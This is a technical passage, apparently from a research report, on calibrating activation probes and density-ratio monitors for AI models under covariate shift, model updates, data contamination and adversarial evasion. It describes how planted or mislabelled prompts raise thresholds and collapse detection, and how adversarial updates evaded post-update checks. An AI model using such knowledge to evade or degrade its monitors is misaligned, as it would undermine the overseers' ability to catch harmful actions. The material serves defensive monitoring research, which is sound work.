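Operators can limit the damage from enormous weights by replacing $w$ with $\min(w,B)$ for some cap $B$. This makes the threshold more stable but undercounts the traffic that has grown most. In Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, the measure of this bias is

$$\Delta_B=\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\big[(w-B)^+\big]=1-\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\big[\min(w,B)\big],$$

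where $(w-B)^+$ is the part of a weight above the cap. The second form is easy to estimate, as one minus the average clipped weight over stored cases, provided the weights are scaled to average 1 before clipping. To make up for the bias, the operator subtracts $\Delta_B$ from the false-positive limit before setting the threshold.

For the Gaussian shift of length 2 and 10,000 stored cases, the trade-off is:

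| Cap on the weights | Bias $\Delta_B$ (percentage points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 183 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 240 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 500 |
| 10 | 28 | 1,540 |

With a 1% limit, only the cap of 1,000 leaves anything after the subtraction, and that cap hardly increases the effective sample size. Clipping is more useful when the limit is loose or when the extreme weights are mostly estimation errors.

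Wang and Goel apply the cap while fitting the ratio instead of afterwards, using a clipped version of least-squares importance fitting. They tested it on wildlife camera photographs, where the shift came from new camera locations and the target was to include the right species 80% of the time. Over 30 trials, their method stayed closer to the target than the unclipped version. The average rate stayed near 80% with low caps but fell well below it with caps of 40 and 80.

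### Testing the assumptions

Weighting can only reuse cases the operator already has. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the formal condition that anything that can occur in new traffic must have had a positive probability in the old. If a product launches in a new language and the store contains no conversations in it, there are no relevant cases to weight more heavily. The correction then describes only the familiar part of the traffic, and the operator can't tell this from the weighted share.

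Covariate shift also requires the probability of harm for a given activation to stay fixed. Suppose an AI agent is told to delete the files in a folder. This may be harmless in a test environment and disastrous in a company's live systems, but the activations will be the same if nothing in the input distinguishes the two. When the agent moves from the test environment to the live systems, stored cases labelled harmless no longer show how often such an activation is harmless.

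Live traffic causes a further problem because it has no labels, so the operator estimates weights from all of it, including any attacks. If the stored cases are all harmless and cover the live traffic, the exact weighted share above a threshold is simply the share of live traffic above it. An operator could count that directly from live scores without estimating any ratio. (Tibshirani and colleagues could not do this, because their scores depended on outcomes that nobody had observed yet.)

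Both methods treat attacks as normal traffic, so the monitor becomes less sensitive as attacks increase. In the earlier Gaussian example, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33 and catches 37% of bad cases. If attacks grow to 10% of live traffic and the operator flags the top 1% of all traffic, the threshold rises to 3.31 and catches only 10% of the attacks.

An operator whose stored traffic includes labelled attacks can avoid this problem. The operator estimates the weights by comparing all live traffic with all stored traffic, then applies them only to the stored harmless cases. This gives the right false-positive rate even if attacks become more common, as long as the store contains the same kinds of attacks as live traffic and the link between activation and harm hasn't changed. As *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes, standard covariate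 shift also assumes that the new distribution is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the calibration data. Attackers who adapt to the monitor violate this assumption.

A small labelled sample of new harmless cases allows a partial check. In his November paper, Pournaderi compares the distribution of their scores with the weighted distribution of the stored scores. A large gap means that the weights are wrong or the link has changed, but a small gap doesn't rule out either problem. The test is also weak at the extreme scores that matter for an alarm. If the distributions differ only there, by 1.5 percentage points, detecting the difference takes roughly 8,000 new cases, which would be enough for the operator to set a new threshold without any weights.

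### Weighting by traffic type or collecting fresh data

Operators can make the weights much easier to estimate by basing them on a few known features, such as language, product or type of task. Tibshirani and colleagues describe the condition under which this works. If $z$ is the type of traffic and activations of each type have the same distribution as before, then

$$\frac{q_{\text{new}}(z,x)}{q_{\text{old}}(z,x)}=\frac{q_{\text{new}}(z)}{q_{\text{old}}(z)}.$$

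In the coding example, the correction requires only the share of coding in today's ordinary traffic, which 1,000 conversations are enough to estimate to within about 3 percentage points. It assumes that coding requests themselves haven't changed, which would be false if, for instance, users had moved from short scripts to day-long agent tasks.

A learned representation is a compromise between a few known features and the full activation. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) computes weights from features that a network has learned to make similar across two data sets. The data sets overlap more in these features than in the raw inputs, so the weights vary less. In a monitor, however, such features could discard a change that affects the scores, which would make the corrected threshold wrong.

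Using fresh harmless data avoids all of these difficulties. The minimum sample for a certified threshold, such as the 299 cases for a 1% limit, is the same however many dimensions the activations have. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives a confidence bound on the false-positive rate that holds at every threshold at once, so the operator can look at the scores before choosing a threshold.

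The sampled cases have to be harmless, but checking this may take little work. If one live case in 10,000 is an attack, a random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of containing any. An attack with a low score hardly affects the threshold, so reviewers can concentrate on the highest-scoring cases and remove any attacks they find. But they have to recognise those attacks, which is hard if the model is hiding what it does.

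Fresh data are therefore the better choice for a tripwire whenever the operator can collect and review them. Weighting by traffic type is most useful before such data exist, for example when a company is about to open a coding product to more customers and can forecast the new mix. It can also help where privacy rules let an operator count conversations by type but not read them. Weights computed from full activations are harder to justify because they need the most data and depend on the assumptions that are hardest to check.

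## Robustness to model updates, contaminated data and evasion

Updating a language model can change a monitor's false-positive rate even when users' prompts stay the same, because the new model computes different activations from them. The data an operator uses to repair the monitor may also contain mislabelled or planted examples, and some people will try to avoid detection.

### Probes after a model update

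Shire and Kim kept linear probes that detect harmful prompts fixed through 16 public model updates. Before each update, at most 1% of stored harmless prompts scored at or above the probe's threshold. They repeated two of the updates on a second data set, which gives 18 settings.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 settings, fell by about 95% in one, and stayed between half and twice its old value in the other seven. The table shows six of the 18.

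| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | True-positive rate, old → new | AUROC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
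| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row is the case in which the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is an average of ratios over many random splits of the harmless prompts, so it differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01.) False alarms and detections rose together, so the probe still ranked prompts well but its threshold was far too low. The case in the last row is more dangerous because detection halved, yet an operator who saw fewer false alarms could easily think the probe had improved.

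In some cases, false positives increased most on harmless prompts that sound alarming. After the first Mistral update, a probe at a middle layer flagged 48.0% of 250 such prompts, up from 5.3%.

Eight of the ten large increases came from the first nine settings, which were mostly updates from a base model to one trained to follow instructions. Shire and Kim also fed prompts to those models without the usual chat formatting, so the kind of update may not have caused the increases. They tested only open models with up to nine billion parameters.

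Even brief fine-tuning can make the threshold produce more false positives than intended. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer of Mistral 7B was 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety data, and 1.6 times its target with Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Longer training did not make the problem worse. Each figure comes from a single training run.

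Ranking can also get worse after an update. Shire and Kim cite a benchmark by Duan in which fine-tuning lowered AUROC by a median of 0.037 over 720 settings, and work by Bakker and Louizos in which it fell by 5 to 10 points on average. In Duan's tests, retraining the probe on the new model's activations recovered nearly all of the loss, but retraining requires labelled prompts.

### Shifted and stretched scores

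Most of the change in the false-positive rate came from two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. If these were $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and are $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, the two-moment model moves each old score $s$ to

$$\tilde s=\mu_1+\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}\,(s-\mu_0)$$

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold.

Suppose harmless scores start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2. If the scores remain normally distributed, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate now gives 6.4%. The higher mean alone would have raised the rate to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%. If harmful scores change in the same way, the ranking and AUROC stay the same.

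The same update increases the false-alarm rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. It raises a 5% rate to 17%, a factor of 3.4, and a 0.1% rate to 1.5%, a factor of 15. Shire and Kim tested targets of 1% and 5%, so their results may understate the problem for a tripwire with a stricter threshold.

In the second group of updates, the two-moment model was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73.0% for a version that used only the shift in the mean. Many of those rates were easy to match because they had barely moved. Among the 22 that did move, the two-moment model was within that factor for 17 and the mean-only version for 9. The model requires scores measured after the update, so it can be used to explain the change but not to forecast it.

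If a score estimates a log-ratio, adding a constant to it multiplies every estimated ratio by the same factor, and multiplying it by a constant raises every ratio to the same power. Reversing both changes restores the old ratios only if the scores of bad cases shifted in the same way as those of harmless ones, which cannot be tested with harmless prompts alone.

### Checks after an update

Shire and Kim compared several ways to detect a damaged threshold, meaning one whose false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. The table covers 156 combinations of update, data set and layer from the first group.

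| Check | Damaged thresholds flagged | Undamaged thresholds cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Rate estimated from the mean and standard deviation of harmless scores | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on harmless scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The direct count is error-prone because it depends on only a few prompts. Of 1,000 harmless prompts, only about ten should exceed a 1% threshold, and that number varies by about three by chance.

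The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a general test for distribution shift that measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. With 1,000 scores in each set, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. If the scores are normally distributed, a shift of 0.15 standard deviations produces a gap this large but raises a 1% false-positive rate only to 1.5%. More data leads to more needless alarms. With 5,000 scores in each set, the test would detect a shift that raises the rate only to 1.2%. The test can also miss real damage. If only the upper tail changed and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 5%, the gap could be just 4 points, which is too small to be significant with 1,000 scores in each set.

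A drift alarm built on a density ratio has the same weakness, because it also responds to any difference between two samples. The problem is much worse when the alarm compares full activations instead of scores. The 25 steps of Alpaca training moved the average harmless activation by 0.45 standard deviations per entry (root mean square), almost entirely in directions that don't affect the probe's score. If the 4,096 entries were independent and normal, the KL divergence would be about 417 nats. A classifier could separate old activations from new ones almost perfectly, but the monitor's false-positive rate was at most 1.6 times its target at any layer. An alarm that compares full activations would go off after almost every update, whether or not the monitor still worked.

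Similarity between the two models' activations did not reliably predict changes in the false-positive rate either. In the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the false-positive rate tripled even though a standard similarity measure was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer. After an update, operators should measure the false-positive rate at the threshold they use.

### Re-setting the threshold

The operator can correct the threshold by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model, scoring them with the old probe and resetting the threshold so that 1% of the new scores reach it. In the first nine settings, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The method requires no new labels, but the operator must have kept the prompts themselves, and they must resemble current harmless traffic. Shire and Kim left no safety margin, so a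 certified threshold would have to be somewhat higher.

Resetting the threshold after a model update doesn't restore the old detection rate. In the case with the largest increase in false alarms, the detection rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the threshold was reset.

A few harmful prompts among the stored ones can undo the repair. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, at most ten may reach the threshold. If ten are harmful and score above every harmless one, the threshold rises to the lowest of their scores. When Shire and Kim contaminated 1% of the stored prompts in this way, the monitor caught 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% after a clean repair.

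Smaller amounts also reduce detection. In the earlier Gaussian example, five such prompts would leave room for only five harmless ones, and detection would fall from 37% to 28%. The false-positive rate stays within its limit throughout, so an operator who checks only that rate will not notice the drop.

Mislabelled prompts have the same effect as planted ones. Reviewing the highest-scoring cases guards against both and, at this sample size, requires reading only a few dozen prompts. Restricting who can change the stored set also helps.

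Using unlabelled live traffic avoids storing prompts, but detection then falls as attacks increase, as in the earlier example. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, a repair that kept a constant share of all traffic above the threshold cut detection to between 20% and 32%.

### What contamination does to the ratio

Contamination can also affect the fitting of the ratio itself. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the reference sample consists of the same kind of bad cases as the comparison sample. The exact ratio between the two samples is then

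$$\frac{r(x)}{(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,r(x)},$$

which has the form of the relative ratio and cannot exceed $1/\varepsilon$. With 1% contamination, a ratio of 65.4 becomes 39.8 and a ratio of 1,000 becomes 91. The values are wrong but the ranking is intact.

In the live-traffic design, contamination can also destroy the ranking. If the reference contains an anomaly at the same rate as live traffic, and nothing else has changed, the exact density ratio is 1 everywhere, so no estimator can find the anomaly from those two samples. If the comparison sample instead consists of known bad cases, a different kind of bad behaviour hidden in the reference will look ordinary.

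Statisticians have developed estimators that limit the influence of contaminated points. Each relies on an assumption about where those points lie.

### Power-divergence losses

In their 2011 paper on ratio matching, Sugiyama and colleagues proposed a family of losses with a setting $\alpha>0$:

$$\mathbb E_q\big[\hat r^{\,1+\alpha}\big]-\Big(1+\frac1\alpha\Big)\mathbb E_p\big[\hat r^{\,\alpha}\big].$$

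This loss is twice the least-squares loss at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the KLIEP loss as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Compared with KLIEP, it multiplies each point's influence on the fit by $\hat r^{\,\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1$, a point with an estimated ratio of 0.1 has a tenth of the influence it would have under KLIEP, and a point with an estimated ratio of 50 has fifty times the influence.

These losses therefore tolerate contaminated points that look ordinary, such as harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful, but not points with very high estimated ratios. In tests with 300 points per sample, KLIEP's error grew rapidly as the contaminated share of the comparison sample rose from zero to 30%, while uLSIF's grew more slowly. But uLSIF was less accurate at low contamination, and its results varied more. Contamination of the reference sample harmed KLIEP less.

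The same tests also show a drawback for monitoring. In one, 70% of the comparison sample formed a narrow peak where the ratio reached about 2.9, and 30% formed a broader one where it reached about 1.2. As $\alpha$ increased, the estimate fitted the high peak and missed the low one. This is useful if the second group is contamination, but if it is a subtler kind of misbehaviour, the monitor will fail to detect it.

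Sugiyama and colleagues left open how robust logistic regression is. If the classifier gives a mislabelled example a 0.1% probability of having its stated label, that example adds 6.9 to the logistic loss, and this amount grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Representation learning for maximization of MI, nonlinear ICA and nonlinear subspaces* (2021) analyses a classification loss to which each example instead adds between 0 and 1. Under certain conditions, the bias from contaminated points can stay small even when there are many of them. A loss of this kind would suit probes trained on unreliable labels.

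### Trimmed estimation

In *Trimmed Density Ratio Estimation*, Liu, Takeda and colleagues (2017) assumed the opposite, that contaminated points have the highest ratios. Their method starts from the log-linear version of KLIEP. At each step it ranks the comparison points by estimated ratio, leaves out a fixed share with the highest ratios and improves the fit to the rest. The overall problem is convex, so the procedure can reach the best solution.

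One test added a single extreme point to 500 comparison points. The ordinary estimate failed completely, while the trimmed estimate was close to the result without the outlier, even though the trimmed share of 10% was only a rough guess. The method assumes the reference sample is clean.

Trimming removes the points with the highest ratios, which are usually the ones a monitor most needs to catch. In live traffic with one anomaly per 1,000 cases, trimming 10% could remove every anomaly from the fit. With known bad cases, trimming removes the clearest examples and keeps mislabelled harmless ones. If a developer trims the top 10% of bad cases in the Gaussian example, the fitted log-ratio changes from $2x-2$ to about $1.8x-1.6$, and the ratio at the 0.1% cut-off falls from 65 to 52. The ranking doesn't change in that example because $x$ is a single number. In activations with thousands of entries,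 the trimmed cases might share a direction that the remaining ones lack, so the ranking could change.

Liu, Takeda and colleagues warn that trimming "should not be abused", because a very large ratio may reflect a real difference. They also used trimming to find such differences, comparing patches of one photograph with patches from three others and treating the trimmed patches as detections. As they trimmed more, they first detected a pencil that appeared only in that photograph, then less unusual objects. An operator reviewing logs could likewise inspect the trimmed activations instead of discarding them.

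### Weighted estimation

Nagumo and Fujisawa (2024), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Doubly Strong Robustness*, multiply both densities by a weight function $w(x)$ that approaches zero far from ordinary data. This leaves the density ratio unchanged because $wp/wq=p/q$. Outliers in either sample get tiny weights, so they hardly affect the fit. A second version, based on the γ-divergence, avoids estimating the ratio's overall scale but is harder to optimise.

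They tested both on pairs of two-dimensional normal distributions with 100 points per sample. In the contaminated case, they replaced 20% of each distribution with outliers. The table shows the mean squared error in the parameter that describes how the two distributions differ.

| Method | Difference of 0.4, clean | Difference of 0.4, contaminated | Difference of 1.6, clean | Difference of 1.6, contaminated |
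|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.06 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| Trimmed | 0.06 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 9.3 |
| Weighted | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| γ-divergence | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Trimming did no better than an unprotected fit here, although it had the correct contaminated share.

*Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (Nagumo and Fujisawa, 2025) proves an error bound for the weighted method. Contamination adds a term proportional to $\varepsilon\nu$, where $\varepsilon$ is the contaminated share and $\nu$ measures how much influence the outliers keep after weighting. Contamination therefore adds little error if outliers are rare or their weights are small. The number of samples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but with the cube of the number of features that differ between the distributions. The proof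 assumes that the log-linear model is correct and that the weight function separates outliers from genuine points.

Choosing such a function for activations would be difficult. The two-dimensional test used $\exp(-\sum_i x_i^4/50)$. For 4,096 independent entries with variance 1, the exponent would vary by about 12.5 between ordinary activations. Their weights would therefore commonly differ by factors of hundreds of thousands, and a handful of activations would determine the fit. A developer would have to rescale the function or apply it to a low-dimensional summary.

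The weighted fit gives no weight to an extreme activation, whether it is an error in the data or the first example of a new failure.

| Method | Contaminated comparison sample | Contaminated reference sample | Anomalies it may discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power divergence | Tolerates points with low ratios | Mild effect in tests | Those that look nearly ordinary |
| Trimmed | Tolerates points with the highest ratios | No protection | The most suspicious |
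| Weighted or γ-divergence | Tolerates points with tiny weights | Tolerates points with tiny weights | Those far from ordinary data |

Robust fitting is safest when the developer knows what the contamination looks like. Otherwise, it is better to have someone examine the points it discounts, or to send them to a separate monitor for inputs unlike either sample.

### Guarantees against an adversary

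People can optimise inputs, or the model itself, against a fixed monitor. The guarantees described so far do not cover this, because they concern averages over distributions that stay fixed while the monitor is in use.

An attacker does not change what harmless users send, so a guarantee about false alarms can still hold. But the measured true-positive rate applies only to bad cases drawn from $p$, and an attacker can choose others. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent entries, the monitor catches 99.95% of bad cases. If an attacker could reliably produce cases like the remaining 0.05%, the monitor would catch none of them, and the results on the old test data would not change.

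A more accurate density ratio does not prevent evasion. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best rule for a fixed distribution $p$ of bad cases, but an attacker can choose bad cases after the rule is in place. Robust estimators don't prevent evasion either, because they only protect the fit from bad training points. Even that protection depends on assumptions. Liu, Takeda and colleagues allow an attacker to inspect the clean data before adding points, but their proof assumes that every added point has a much higher ratio than any genuine one, which an attacker has no reason to ensure.

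Checks run after an update have similar limits. Shire and Kim produced updates designed to weaken detection of one category of harm. For one of three categories, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the AUROC check or the estimated-rate check. Testing the monitor on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed all three attempts. But they designed this test after seeing the attack's results, and it works only while the prompts stay secret and cover the category under attack.

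An operator should not treat a low ratio as evidence of safety when someone may be trying to produce one. By Bayes' rule, a ratio of 0.01 divides the odds that a case is bad by 100, but only if bad cases still follow the distribution $p$. An attacker who can keep the ratio low for bad cases may make it uninformative.

This matters most when the ratio is the only safeguard, since a single miss then lets the harmful action go ahead. A second monitor helps to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Two ratios computed from the same activations may well miss the same attacks. Checking the model's output and limiting the actions it can take without approval provide protection that does not depend on the activations.
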